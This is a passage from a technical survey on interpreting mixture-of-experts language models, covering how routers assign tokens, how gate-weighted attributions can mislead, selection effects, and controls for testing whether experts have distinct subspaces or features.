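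The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes an extreme case from preliminary experiments with a small, very sparse model. The biases in the lower layers kept growing until they swamped the router's scores. The expert with the highest bias then took nearly all the tokens, so the logits barely affected which expert ran.

Some layers do not use logits to select experts. In the first several layers of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a fixed hash function picks the experts based on the token's number in the vocabulary, so the token "bank" goes to the same experts whether the text is about rivers or money. Each expert in such a layer receives a fixed set of vocabulary entries, and any resemblance among its hidden states comes from those entries and their contexts. Later layers in DeepSeek-V4 use learned scores, but with another function in place of the sigmoid.

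### When gate weights and contributions mislead

Shared experts have no router logit, so they are absent from any attribution based on logits. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a study of tiny bilingual models, gives the layer's output as the shared expert's output plus the weighted sum of the routed ones, with no gate weight on the shared expert. The readout becomes

w·y = w·u_shared + Σ gⱼ(w·uⱼ)

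If the shared expert adds 4.0 to the readout in the earlier example, the total is 5.17, and the two routed experts together supply only 23% of it. Their gate weights still sum to one, so they don't show that most of the readout came from the shared expert. GLM-4.5-Air, which Bandarkar and colleagues analysed, has a shared expert of this kind.

Experts also write vectors of different lengths. Suppose u₁ has length 2 and u₂ has length 10. After multiplication by the gate weights, expert 1 adds a vector of length 1.46 and expert 2 adds one of length 2.69. The length of gⱼuⱼ is a better measure of how much an expert writes than gⱼ alone. It doesn't show whether any later component reads the vector's direction, so the readout is still needed.

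Experts' contributions can have opposite signs. If w·u₁ = 5 and w·u₂ = −12, the experts contribute 3.66 and −3.23, for a total readout of only 0.43. As percentages of that total, the contributions are about 850% and −750%. Zhuo and colleagues avoid such figures by setting negative contributions to zero. This affected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 of the eight selected experts per active latent, depending on the layer. Zeroing is reasonable for finding the experts that activate a latent, but it hides the experts that suppress one. Reporting signed contributions alongside the total shows both kinds.

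An expert can change a later component's readout along a direction the expert didn't write to, because the model normalises the stream before that component reads it. Suppose, for simplicity, that normalisation divides the stream by its length. A stream of (3, 4) has length 5, so a readout along the first coordinate gives 0.6. If an expert adds (0, 8), the stream becomes (3, 12) and the readout falls to about 0.24.

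Researchers usually keep the linear split by treating the rescaling factor as fixed at its recorded value. The contributions then add up correctly for the recorded run, but they can't be used to predict what would happen without the expert, because removing it would change the factor.

A researcher can catch several of these errors by checking that the contributions of the routed and shared experts sum to w·y, as computed from the recorded layer output. If they don't, the researcher has probably used the wrong gate weights or left something out. The check can't catch an activation taken from the wrong place in the model.

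### Who reads an activation and who wrote it

The router computes its logits from x before any expert in the layer runs. A high logit for expert 5 therefore means that expert 5 is about to receive x as input, not that it helped produce x. Earlier components produced x. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hidden state that reaches the experts of the 25th layer contains 192 expert outputs, eight from each of the 24 previous layers.

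To say who wrote a direction in x, a researcher needs the outputs and gate weights of those earlier layers:

w·x = w·(embedding) + Σ w·(attention outputs) + Σ gⱼ(w·uⱼ)

where the last sum runs over the selected experts of every earlier layer, and x is the stream before normalisation. Even this does not trace everything to its origin. The attention outputs carry information from other tokens, which other experts may have written there. The same sum works for a router logit, with the router's vector in place of w, so it can also trace a routing decision back to earlier components.

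Activations recorded after the layer mix both cases, because the stream is then x + y and this layer's experts added only y. Suppose w·x = 10 and w·y = 1.17. The experts that ran supply about 10% of the readout, so labeling the activation by their logits would attribute to them a value that was mostly present before they ran. The same problem affects an SAE trained on the residual stream, because a difference in its latents between two routed sets may have existed before either expert ran.

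The equation needs changing for some newer models. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examines DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four parallel residual streams and mixes them between layers. One layer's output can still be split the same way, but adding contributions across layers requires tracking how the model reads from, writes to and mixes the four streams.

### Matching the attribution to the claim

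Counted assignment of the hidden states that enter the layer is the natural choice for a claim about inputs. An expert receives x in full however small its gate weight is, because the weight is applied only to the expert's output. Repeating the analysis with hard assignment helps show whether an overlap between two experts comes from tokens they share. Neither version supports a conclusion about the experts' outputs.

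A claim about what experts output requires their output vectors uⱼ. The unweighted vectors show which directions an expert writes when it runs, and the weighted vectors gⱼuⱼ show what reaches the residual stream. For a claim about a particular feature with direction w, the right quantities are the signed contributions gⱼ(w·uⱼ).

A claim about causes requires an intervention, because even an exact contribution doesn't predict what happens when the route changes. In the first worked example, expert 1 contributed 0.37 to a readout of 1.17. Yet raising its logit slightly lowers the readout, since more weight for expert 1 means less for expert 2. The rate of change is

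g₁(w·u₁ − w·y) = 0.731 × (0.5 − 1.17) = −0.49

which has the same form as the gradient that Yoon and colleagues derive for the training loss.

The result also depends on how the researcher removes an expert. Deleting expert 1's output and leaving the other gate weight unchanged lowers the readout to 0.81. If the researcher instead lowers expert 1's logit until the router no longer selects it, expert 3 takes its place. Experts 2 and 3 then have gate weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and if w·u₃ is zero, the readout rises to 2.19. Bandarkar et al. and Chen et al. both intervene on the logits, so they measure the effect of replacing an expert with the one that has the next-highest logit.

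## Why can a dense model not test the claim?

Much of what researchers know about features and directions comes from dense models, but a dense model cannot test whether one expert uses directions that another lacks. That comparison requires at least two sets of weights and a rule inside the model that assigns tokens to each set. A dense layer has neither, because every token passes through the same weights. If we treated it as an MoE layer with a single expert, that expert's routed set would be the whole corpus, and there would be no other expert to compare it with.

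Tian and colleagues compared the distances between experts with the variation within each routed set, and this comparison depends heavily on the router. It weights each hidden state by the model's gate weights and gives busier experts more influence on the measure of variation. A dense layer has no gate weights or separate experts, so the test can't return even a negative result.

A researcher can still divide a dense model's activations into groups, but the division is the researcher's own. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, did this for the dense models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Their method divides activation space into regions, each with a centre and its own ten-dimensional subspace. It also gives every activation one weight per region, and these weights add up to one. They look like gate weights, but the language model never computes them. The researcher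 also chooses the number of regions. Shafran and colleagues fitted about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to the same models, whereas the number of experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B is fixed at 128.

Many of the regions were meaningful. One in Llama covered films of several genres, and another was centred on the word "National". Activations can therefore form clusters with their own local subspaces in a model without experts, so finding such clusters in a dense model doesn't support the claim about experts.

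If one small set of directions described all of a dense model's activations, that wouldn't refute the claim that experts have representations of their own. It would show how one network represents its inputs, but the experts in an MoE layer have different weights, which training adjusted on different tokens. Dense models do provide evidence about assumptions that both architectures share, such as whether features are directions.

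### How sorting alone can separate directions

Suppose a layer receives two kinds of token in equal numbers. Hidden states for the first kind are (2, 0, 1) or (−2, 0, 1), so they vary along the first axis. Hidden states for the second kind are (0, 2, −1) or (0, −2, −1), so they vary along the second axis. The third coordinate shows which kind a token is.

Suppose the tokens are then sorted by the sign of the third coordinate, as a linear router with the vectors (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) would do. PCA gives a leading direction of (1, 0, 0) for one group and (0, 1, 0) for the other, which are 90 degrees apart. At rank one, the groups meet the strictest standard for disjoint subspaces, even if a single network processes all of the tokens.

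Recording outputs instead of inputs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the network halves its input, which six ReLU neurons can do. Its outputs are (±1, 0, 0.5) for the first kind of token and (0, ±1, −0.5) for the second, so the two sets of outputs still have orthogonal leading directions. An MoE layer with two identical copies of this network as its experts would give the same outputs if it selected one copy per token with a gate weight of 1.

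This is a *selection effect*, a difference between routed sets caused by how the router sorted the tokens rather than by what the experts do.

The sorting doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose the rule puts each token in the right group with probability p and makes its errors at random. The variances in the first group are then:

- 4p along the first axis
- 4(1 − p) along the second axis
- 4p(1 − p) along the third axis

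The first axis has the largest variance whenever p is above 0.5, and by symmetry the second axis does in the other group. A rule that is right only 51% of the time therefore produces leading directions 90 degrees apart, even though the two largest variances in each group, 2.04 and 1.96, are nearly equal. Keeping two directions per group would show that both groups vary along the same two axes, as in the earlier example of two experts that share two features. But with perfect sorting, each group varies along only one axis, so keeping a second direction wouldn't help.

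Real routers probably produce some selection effect. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) found that similar hidden states received similar router logits in every model it examined. A linear router should behave this way, because an expert's logits for two tokens with hidden states x and x′ differ by r·(x − x′), where r is the expert's router vector, and this difference is small when x and x′ are close together. Hidden states that are far apart can have similar or different logits. If an MoE model's activations form regions like those in Llama and Gemma, a router that sends nearby hidden states to the same experts will send different mixtures of regions to different experts. The experts' routed sets could then have different subspaces even if all the experts computed the same function.

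A researcher can separate the two explanations by running both experts on the same token. If the experts are identical copies, they will give identical outputs, however different the tokens usually routed to them are. This comparison is impossible in a dense layer, which has only one function to run.

### An exact dense-layer method that fails in an MoE layer

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* contains an analysis that works in dense layers but has no counterpart in an MoE layer. It uses pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" to find the direction v along which the hidden states of true and false sentences differ most. It then examines which part of a gated feed-forward network writes along v.

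Each neuron in such a network multiplies two numbers, a gate g and a value u. The network's contribution along v is w·(g ⊙ u), where w says how strongly each neuron writes along v. For a true sentence t and a false sentence f, the difference splits exactly into a gate term and a value term:

w·(g_t ⊙ u_t − g_f ⊙ u_f) = w·(Δg ⊙ ū) + w·(ḡ ⊙ Δu)

Δ is a quantity's value on the true sentence minus its value on the false one, and a bar marks the average of the two values. Suppose a neuron with w = 1 has g = 2 and u = 3 on the true sentence, and g = 1 and u = 1 on the false one. The total difference is 6 − 1 = 5, of which the gate term contributes 1 × 2 = 2 and the value term contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3.

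In dense models, true and false sentences became harder to tell apart after a certain layer. The study averaged either the gates or the values over each pair of true and false sentences, so that the averaged part was the same for both. In six of the seven models, averaging the values restored more of the lost separation than averaging the gates.

In an MoE layer, a researcher can still separate the layer's total output from that of attention. But the split inside the feed-forward network no longer works, because the two sentences may go to different experts. A made-up example shows why subtracting one expert's neurons from the other's would be meaningless. Suppose the true sentence goes to an expert with g = (2, 1) and u = (3, 1), the false one goes to an expert with g = (1, 2) and u = (1, 2), and every w is 1. Matching the neurons in the order listed gives a gate term of 0.5 and a value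 term of 1.5. Reversing the order of the second expert's neurons doesn't change what the model computes, but the terms become 0 and 2.

If both sentences go to the same expert, a researcher could apply the split inside that expert, with an extra term for any change in its gate weight, though the study doesn't include this analysis.

One study tested whether a pattern from dense models carries over to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. At the layers of interest, the feed-forward networks of seven dense models wrote against the truth direction, with effect sizes from −0.41 to −1.43. The study predicted before the run that two small Granite MoE models would do the same. The larger one instead had an effect size of +0.47, though its attention behaved much as it did in the dense models. The study suggests that this may have happened because the two sentences in a pair went to different experts,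 but it didn't check how many experts they shared.

The study also counts the smaller Granite model as an exception, which is less convincing. Its effect size of −0.58 is within the dense range and was measured around layer 19, although the study elsewhere puts this model's peak at layer 11. The one clear exception left, from a single-author preprint, is enough to show that a regularity in dense models may fail in an MoE model, but not that routing is the cause.

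### Could a dense layer contain hidden experts?

In a dense layer with ReLU neurons, many neurons output zero for any given token, so the layer might already contain experts that nobody has labelled. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this idea in *MoEfication* (2021) on T5, an older family of language models. In a fine-tuned T5-Large, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. Zhang and colleagues divided each feed-forward layer into groups of 32 neurons and trained a small router to predict which groups would be most active. The converted model ran only 20% of the neurons for each input.

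The table gives its accuracy in percent on three tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and reading comprehension (RACE).

| Grouping of neurons | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Neurons often active together | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Neurons with similar reading directions | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
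| Random groups | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |

The layers have some structure, since both deliberate groupings beat the random one by up to four points. But random groups keep most of the accuracy, and the two deliberate groupings work about equally well despite following different principles. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum over its neurons, so with every group switched on, any grouping gives exactly the original output. The original computation therefore provides no basis for choosing one grouping over another.

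The converted models can even look specialised. In a converted T5-Small, the inputs that reached a rarely selected group resembled one another much more than they resembled the inputs of other groups. T5-Small was trained without experts, so finding the same pattern in an MoE model would not by itself show that the experts caused it.

A stronger version of the objection counts each ReLU neuron as a tiny expert with its own routed set, since the neuron is active on only some tokens and the model itself determines which. This is a legitimate way to describe the layer, but it changes the claim. Each such expert would write along a single direction, so the question would be whether neurons have different directions. For any larger unit, an analyst would again have to choose the groups.

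The description also fits many recent models less well, because their activation functions rarely output exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues had to train a version of BERT, another older language model, with ReLUs before they could convert it. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) extends the clustering to gated networks, where each neuron has two reading directions. The clustering requires choosing one of them, and the method uses the gate's.

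In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) train a new layer, called a *Mixture of Decoders*, to imitate a frozen dense one. A gate selects a few experts for each token. The version for Llama-3.2-3B has as many as 86,015 experts. All the experts share their neurons and one writing matrix D, but each multiplies the coordinates of D's output by its own list of numbers. If D gives (4, 2) for a token, an expert with the numbers (1, 0.5) writes (4, 1), and one with (0.5, 2) writes (2, 4).

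In four dense models with up to 3 billion parameters, replacing a layer with a Mixture of Decoders harmed next-token prediction less than replacing it with a transcoder, a wide network with few active neurons. Some experts were also good predictors of a news article's topic. So a sparse combination of specialised parts can approximate a dense layer.

The gate and the experts belong to a new network, so they don't show that the dense layer contains those parts. The new network's design also determines in advance whether the experts' output subspaces can differ. As long as none of an expert's numbers is zero, its writing matrix has the same rank as D. If D can write to the whole stream, so can every expert, and their full output subspaces are identical. The trained layers also tended to develop one shared expert that handled a common transformation, though Oldfield and colleagues could train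 versions without it that performed slightly worse.

In an MoE model, researchers can test the router's assignments directly. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own small sparse dictionary, and used only the dictionaries of the experts that ran. These explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' gate-weighted outputs. The figure fell to 38.7% when they shuffled which dictionary went with which expert for each text sequence. A dense model has no experts, so researchers can't make this comparison. Some train an extra router on dense activations, but that router is part of their tool, not part of the model.

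Not all of the margin reflects features that the experts learned. An expert in this model can write to at most 704 of the stream's 2,816 dimensions, so knowing which expert produced an output narrows down the subspace before any dictionary is trained. It also gives information about the kind of token, so a selection effect could contribute to the margin. The experiment covers one layer and ten million training tokens.

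### Turning a dense model into an MoE model

Developers can also copy a dense model's feed-forward network several times, add a router and continue training. This method, called *upcycling*, seems to give the dense model the experts it lacked.

Immediately after copying, all the experts compute the same function. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) points out that routing therefore makes no difference to the layer's output. If every selected expert outputs u and the gate weights sum to one, the weighted sum is u. But each expert already has its own routed set of tokens, and a subspace analysis of those sets could find differences between experts. Any such difference would be a pure selection effect, even though the model is a real MoE.

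Further training may barely separate the experts. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DeRS*, examined an upcycled vision-language model with four experts per MoE layer. In its first and last MoE layers, the trained experts' weights had cosine similarities above 0.999, both with one another and with the original network. The experts' outputs are probably very similar too, though weight similarity doesn't measure this directly. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* argues that training the dense model for longer makes the problem worse, because the copied weights are already close to optimal and further training changes them less.

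Routing can also stay nearly even across experts. In the last layer of a model upcycled in the standard way, *Router Upcycling* (2025) found average routing weights for code between 0.109 and 0.135. With a redesigned router, the weights for mathematics ranged more widely, from about 0.05 to 0.28.

Other methods make the experts different from the start:

- *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) replaces a chosen share of each copy's neurons with random ones.
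- *Marco-MoE* (2026) cuts the dense network into slices, so each expert begins with only some of its neurons.
- *SPRI* (2026) keeps a copy of the dense network as a shared expert and builds the routed experts' writing matrices from separate sets of its singular directions.

These methods are strong evidence against using a dense model to settle the question. The same dense network could be the starting point for experts that remain almost identical, or for experts whose directions the developers separated on purpose. Its measurements would be the same in both cases, so we couldn't use them to predict which kind of MoE model it would become. Upcycling can show how experts diverge, but that evidence comes from the MoE model after the dense network has been copied.

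### What dense models are useful for

Dense models are most useful as controls. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) divided the neurons of Mistral, a dense language model, into 128 clusters per layer, and did the same for a randomly initialised version. The clustering method always returns the requested number of groups, even from random weights, so only structure beyond what appears in the random version can be attributed to training.

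A researcher can estimate the selection effect with a similar comparison, by sorting a dense model's tokens into pseudo-experts (groups with no real expert behind them) and measuring the angles between the groups' subspaces. If a linear rule produces groups whose subspaces are typically 60 degrees apart, the same angle between real experts is no evidence that the experts caused it. A larger angle between real experts would be more interesting, but it could still mean only that the trained router sorts tokens more sharply than the researcher's rule.

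## What measurements and controls would show distinct subspaces?

Two experts that compute the same function can have subspaces separated by a large angle if the sample has too few tokens, the rank is poorly chosen, or the router sends each expert different tokens. A convincing test needs a fixed way to measure the angle, and controls that show how large it would be if the experts had no representations of their own.

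### From a routed set to an angle

To compare the input subspaces of two experts, a researcher works through five steps.

1. Collect the hidden states in each expert's routed set.
2. Subtract the set's average hidden state from each one (*centring*), or leave it in.
3. Run PCA and keep the p strongest directions. Write them as the columns of a matrix U for one expert and V for the other.
4. Compute UᵀV, a p × p matrix, and find its singular values. Each is the cosine of one principal angle θ.
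5. Summarise the p angles in one number.

Three summaries are common:

- mean squared cosine: c = (1/p) Σ cos²θ
- chordal distance: √((1/p) Σ sin²θ) = √(1 − c)
- geodesic distance: √(Σ θ²), with the angles in radians

Tian and colleagues use the chordal distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Liu uses the geodesic distance, which has a maximum of (π/2)√p for p directions, or about 3.51 for five.

Two pairs of subspaces can have the same chordal distance but different geodesic distances. A floor and a wall have angles of 0 and 90 degrees, which give a chordal distance of 0.71 and a geodesic distance of 1.57. Two planes in four dimensions can have two angles of 45 degrees, which give the same chordal distance but a geodesic distance of 1.11. The full list of angles is worth reporting because it shows that the floor and the wall share a direction and the other two planes don't.

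### Centring, rank and sample size

Suppose expert A receives the hidden states (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), and expert B receives (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). Without centring, the strongest direction is (1, 0, 0) for both. With centring, the strongest directions are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart. If A instead receives (10, 0, ±1) and B receives (0, 10, ±1), the strongest directions are identical with centring and 90 degrees apart without it. Tian and colleagues centre the hidden states when they compare experts, so their distances don't reflect differences between the experts' average hidden states.

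Multiplying each hidden state by its gate weight before PCA can let the average hidden state determine the strongest direction, even with centring. Liu's formula does this multiplication, although the appendix on the paper's small-scale experiments describes the gate weights as sample weights, which is a different calculation. Suppose A's gate weight is 0.4 on half of its tokens and 0.6 on the rest, independently of the second coordinate. The multiplied hidden states then have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.26 along the second, so the strongest direction is (1, 0, 0) again. If B's gate weights behave the same way, the two experts appear to share their main direction. Weighting the covariance matrix, as described earlier, avoids this.

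If the rank p is too low, experts with the same features can look disjoint, as an earlier example showed. Too high a rank hides real differences, because every angle is zero once p reaches the dimension of the residual stream. A sensible choice is the smallest rank that covers a set share of the variance, with the comparison repeated for several shares. Liu's five directions probably cover little more than half of the variance, since the first four covered about 50% for the experts in Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE.

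That share can change a lot with the data. Liu (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering*, trained small networks on random Gaussian inputs and counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variance. The dense network needed about three, and the experts usually needed more than twenty. In a three-layer transformer trained on WikiText, the dense layer needed about twenty and each expert needed three. Liu attributes the reversal to the structure of language, but the architecture changed as well. A researcher should therefore fix the corpus and ranks in advance and repeat the analysis on a second corpus.

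Small samples tilt the estimated directions. For independent, normally distributed data, sampling error tips a direction with variance λ₁ towards one with variance λ₂ by an angle whose squared sine averages about

λ₁λ₂ / (n(λ₁ − λ₂)²)

where n is the number of tokens. With 2,048 tokens and variances of 2 and 1, the tilt is about 2 degrees. With variances of 1.1 and 1, it is about 13 degrees. Directions just inside and just outside the cutoff at rank p often have nearly equal variances, so much of the noise arises there. Tokens from the same document are not independent, which makes matters worse.

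Tian and colleagues include an expert in this comparison only if it has at least 2,048 tokens. In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, between 78 and 82 of the 128 experts qualified, depending on the layer. A threshold is necessary, but it leaves out the experts that run least often on the chosen corpus, which may include the most specialised ones.

### Noise and chance

The simplest control for noise is to split one expert's tokens into two halves, fit a subspace to each half and measure the angles between them. The halves should come from different documents, so that neighbouring tokens are not split between them. If the halves are typically 40 degrees apart, an angle of 45 degrees between two experts is little evidence that their subspaces differ. The comparison between experts must use sets of the same size as the halves, because larger sets would make it less noisy than the control.

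Tian and colleagues measure variation within a routed set by comparing an expert's whole subspace with subspaces fitted to small neighbourhoods of 256 similar hidden states. The neighbourhoods may really differ from one another, and 256 points are few for estimating 128 directions. Both would raise the measured variation within experts and make the separation between experts look smaller by comparison.

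The overlap expected by chance between two random subspaces of rank p, in a stream with d dimensions, is a mean squared cosine of p/d on average, which gives a chordal distance of about √(1 − p/d). A random unit vector's squared length is spread evenly over the d dimensions on average, so projecting the vector onto one subspace keeps an average share p/d of its squared length. Each direction in the other subspace is a random vector of this kind.

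| Subspaces | Mean squared cosine by chance | Chordal distance by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 128 of 2,048 dimensions (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 0.063 | 0.968 |
| 128 of 2,816 dimensions (Gemma 4 26B-A4B) | 0.045 | 0.977 |
| 128 of 4,096 dimensions (Mixtral) | 0.031 | 0.984 |
| 5 of 4,096 dimensions (Mixtral) | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Liu compares the distances between experts with the maximum possible distance, 3.51. The expected geodesic distance between two random sets of five directions in Mixtral's residual stream is about 3.45, while Liu's averages for Mixtral were between 2.06 and 2.55. The experts' main directions therefore overlap far more than chance would predict.

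Such a result counts against orthogonal subspaces, but it doesn't show that the experts have anything in common beyond what all tokens share. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, so subspaces computed from almost any two samples of them will overlap more than random subspaces do.

Shuffling the routes gives a better baseline for the angles between experts' subspaces. The researcher reassigns each token's whole route, including its gate weights, to a randomly chosen token. Every expert keeps the same load, and experts run together as often as before, but a token's route no longer depends on its content. If real experts are no further apart than shuffled ones, unequal loads and the general shape of the hidden states explain the angles. Shuffling only within documents also keeps each expert's mix of topics roughly the same.

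### Separating the experts from the sorting

Real experts will probably pass the tests so far because of the selection effect alone. Pseudo-experts show how large that effect is, and a researcher can make them in two ways:

- With a *random linear router*, each pseudo-expert gets a random vector. A token goes to the k pseudo-experts whose vectors have the highest dot products with its hidden state, and an added constant for each pseudo-expert brings its load into line with that of a real expert.
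- With *clustering*, an algorithm such as k-means groups the hidden states by distance, into as many groups as there are experts and with similar sizes.

The random router usually sorts tokens loosely and clustering sorts them sharply, so together they give a range for comparison. Both controls are worth running on the MoE layer under study and on a dense model of similar size, because the MoE model's hidden states already reflect the outputs of experts in earlier layers and the dense model's do not. If the two models' hidden states have different widths, (c − p/d)/(1 − p/d) puts the overlaps on a common scale, where 0 is chance and 1 means identical subspaces.

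Dense layers may also have some expert-like structure. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) reports that sparse models approximate dense layers well. The control is meant to capture this kind of structure, which would come from training without a router.

In a three-layer transformer with eight experts, Liu measured an average geodesic distance between experts of 2.46 with top-2 routing and 0.48 with *fully soft* routing, where every expert processes every token and only the gate weights differ. Liu concludes that sparse routing separates the experts. But much of the gap could arise just because top-2 routing sends different tokens to different experts, while under soft routing all the experts have nearly the same inputs. It is also unclear from the paper whether the experts' parameters stayed fixed between the two conditions.

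The following made-up results, for rank 128 in a stream of 2,048 dimensions, show how the controls work together.

| Comparison | Mean squared cosine |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one expert's tokens | 0.88 |
| Experts with shuffled routes | 0.86 |
| Pseudo-experts from a random linear router | 0.55 |
| Pseudo-experts from clustering | 0.31 |
| Real experts | 0.30 |
| Random subspaces | 0.06 |

Neither noise nor differences in their loads can explain the difference between the real experts. Their subspaces are far from orthogonal. But clustering without any experts produces almost the same separation, so these figures wouldn't be a reason to think the experts have sub-bases of their own.

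A sharper control for outputs is to split the tokens routed to one expert into two groups with a random linear rule, then compare the groups' output subspaces. The same expert produced both sets of outputs, so any angle between the subspaces beyond noise comes from how the tokens were selected. Running two different experts on the same tokens removes this selection effect, though it means giving an expert some tokens it never receives in normal use.

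Comparing tokens near the selection boundary avoids that problem. One group contains tokens for which the router narrowly picks expert A over expert B for the last place, and the other contains tokens for which it narrowly picks B over A. As the margins shrink, the two groups should become statistically alike, and their input subspaces should converge. If A's outputs on the first group still differ from B's outputs on the second, the difference comes from the experts.

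This needs a lot of data. A layer with 128 experts has 16,256 ordered pairs, so a million tokens would supply only about 62 per pair if all pairs were equally common, and fewer after the researcher drops tokens with wide margins. A Mixtral layer has only 56 ordered pairs, so the same million tokens would supply almost 18,000 per pair. In larger layers, a researcher can pool each expert's rivals and compare the tokens the expert narrowly received with those it narrowly missed.

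### Does each expert need its own dictionary?

Comparing subspaces can miss differences between experts when features are in superposition, because two experts can fill the same subspace with different features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can test more directly whether the experts' features differ. The researcher trains one SAE on the outputs uⱼ of each expert and a shared SAE on outputs pooled from all experts, with the same number of active latents per vector in every SAE.

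A shared SAE can be "equal in size" to one expert's SAE or to all of them combined. Suppose each of 128 experts has an SAE with 8,192 latents. A shared SAE with 8,192 latents is at a disadvantage because it must cover all the experts. One with 1,048,576 latents could in principle contain every separate dictionary, so it should rarely do worse. It is more useful to measure how large the shared SAE must be to match the separate ones. A size near 8,192 would mean that the experts share most of their features, and a size near a million would mean that they share very few.

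The researcher should also test each expert's SAE on every other expert's outputs. Zhuo and colleagues evaluate their SAEs by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which suits this purpose:

FVU = (average squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the outputs)

A researcher can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each expert's outputs, test it on every expert's outputs, and measure the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for always guessing the average output. With 128 experts, the results form a 128 × 128 grid. Training an SAE on each half of one expert's outputs and testing it on the other half shows how low the FVU can go on new data. Before testing an SAE on another expert, the researcher should adjust for that expert's average output and typical vector length, because an SAE may fail on vectors ten times longer than those it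 was trained on even if the directions match.

An SAE trained on one expert's outputs can score poorly on another's because it covers too few dimensions, rather than because the experts have different features. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an expert's outputs span at most 768 of the residual stream's 2,048 dimensions. A random subspace of that size holds 37.5% of the variance in another expert's outputs on average, so an SAE confined to it would have an FVU of at least about 0.63. Running the same test on experts with random weights would show how much of the poor score comes from this limit. Experts in Mixtral and GPT-OSS-20B don't have this limit.

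Each SAE also needs enough varied data. Zhuo and colleagues trained each of theirs on about 3.2 billion tokens and took only 512 activations from any one text, to keep each batch diverse. With even routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a corpus of that size would yield about 200 million outputs per expert. Each SAE also needs a large enough dictionary, because an expert's tokens rarely share one theme. *RouterInterp* took the 20 latents that best predicted each expert's selection and grouped them by meaning, which gave an average of about 11 groups per expert in both OLMoE-1B-7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

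The closest existing work is Bistras and Johnson's set of small dictionaries for the experts in one layer of Gemma 4. Their result for shuffled dictionaries is an average over many wrong pairings of dictionary and expert. Separate results for every pairing would show which experts are interchangeable. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes an SAE made of several expert autoencoders, but it learns its own router, so its experts don't correspond to experts in a language model. Replacing that router with the language model's recorded routes would make the design a test of whether the model's experts have representations of their own.

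All of this depends on recording the experts' outputs before the layer adds them up. Theory suggests that separating them afterwards can be hard. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, study how well a statistician could recover the individual experts from inputs and final outputs alone. With K active experts, where K is at least 2, their bound on the error grows in proportion to

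Δ^−(2K−2) √(log n / n)

where n is the number of observations and Δ is the average difference between the two most similar experts. Halving Δ multiplies the bound by 4 when two experts are active and by 16,384 when eight are. With only one active expert, Δ drops out of the bound.

These are upper limits on the error, so recovery may be easier in practice. The model also differs from a transformer layer because each observation comes from one randomly chosen active expert, not from the weighted sum of the active experts. The problem can be avoided with open weights, but it is a reason for caution about SAEs trained on a layer's combined output.

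### What a lens for each expert would add

Dictionaries describe what experts write, not how later layers use it. The *Jacobian lens*, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, estimates that use with a linear map from a layer to the end of the model. *jspace-lenses*, a collection of ready-made lenses, gives the definition:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the residual stream after the chosen layer and h_final is the stream at the end. To read a hidden state, the researcher multiplies it by J, normalises the result and converts it into scores for the words in the vocabulary. *Anthropic's J-lens*, an engineer's analysis, explains that one backward pass through the model gives one row of J, and that averaging over many positions and prompts reduces the noise.

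In an MoE model, that average also combines tokens that take different routes. Suppose the residual stream carries a direction forward with a factor of 1. On half of the tokens, expert A adds 1 to that factor, and on the other half, expert B subtracts 1. The factor is then 2 for tokens sent to A and 0 for tokens sent to B, but the average is 1, the same as it would be if neither expert had any effect.

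*Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* is a lens of this sort for Inkling, a model with about 950 billion parameters and 256 routed experts per layer. It has one matrix per layer, averaged over 250 prompts. Versions fitted to two halves of the prompts had a median similarity of 0.997 out of a maximum of 1. This rules out much of the noise but not the problem in the example, because both halves average over routes in the same way.

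No one appears to have published a Jacobian lens for individual experts. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, offers fitted lenses for 36 models and supports the GPT-OSS family, but doesn't mention separate lenses for experts. Liu's Jacobians for individual experts stop at the expert's own output, so they don't cover later layers.

A researcher could build a lens for one expert by averaging the same derivatives only over tokens that the expert processed. The 256 matrices for one layer of Inkling, each with 6,144 × 6,144 entries, would take about 39 gigabytes, so storage is no obstacle for a single layer. The selection effect also applies here, since later layers may treat French and German tokens differently whichever expert handled them. The lens would require the same controls as the subspaces: halves of one expert's tokens, shuffled routes and tokens near the selection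 boundary.

### Models with a known answer

A method that finds no separation in an ordinary MoE model may be too weak to detect it. Models whose developers built in some form of separation can serve as positive controls, provided the researcher knows what each one separates.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts*, give each expert a learned subspace inside the router. With Uₑ for an orthonormal basis of expert e's subspace, the gate weight is

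gₑ = exp(κₑ‖Uₑᵀx‖²) / Σ exp(κⱼ‖Uⱼᵀx‖²), summed over all experts j

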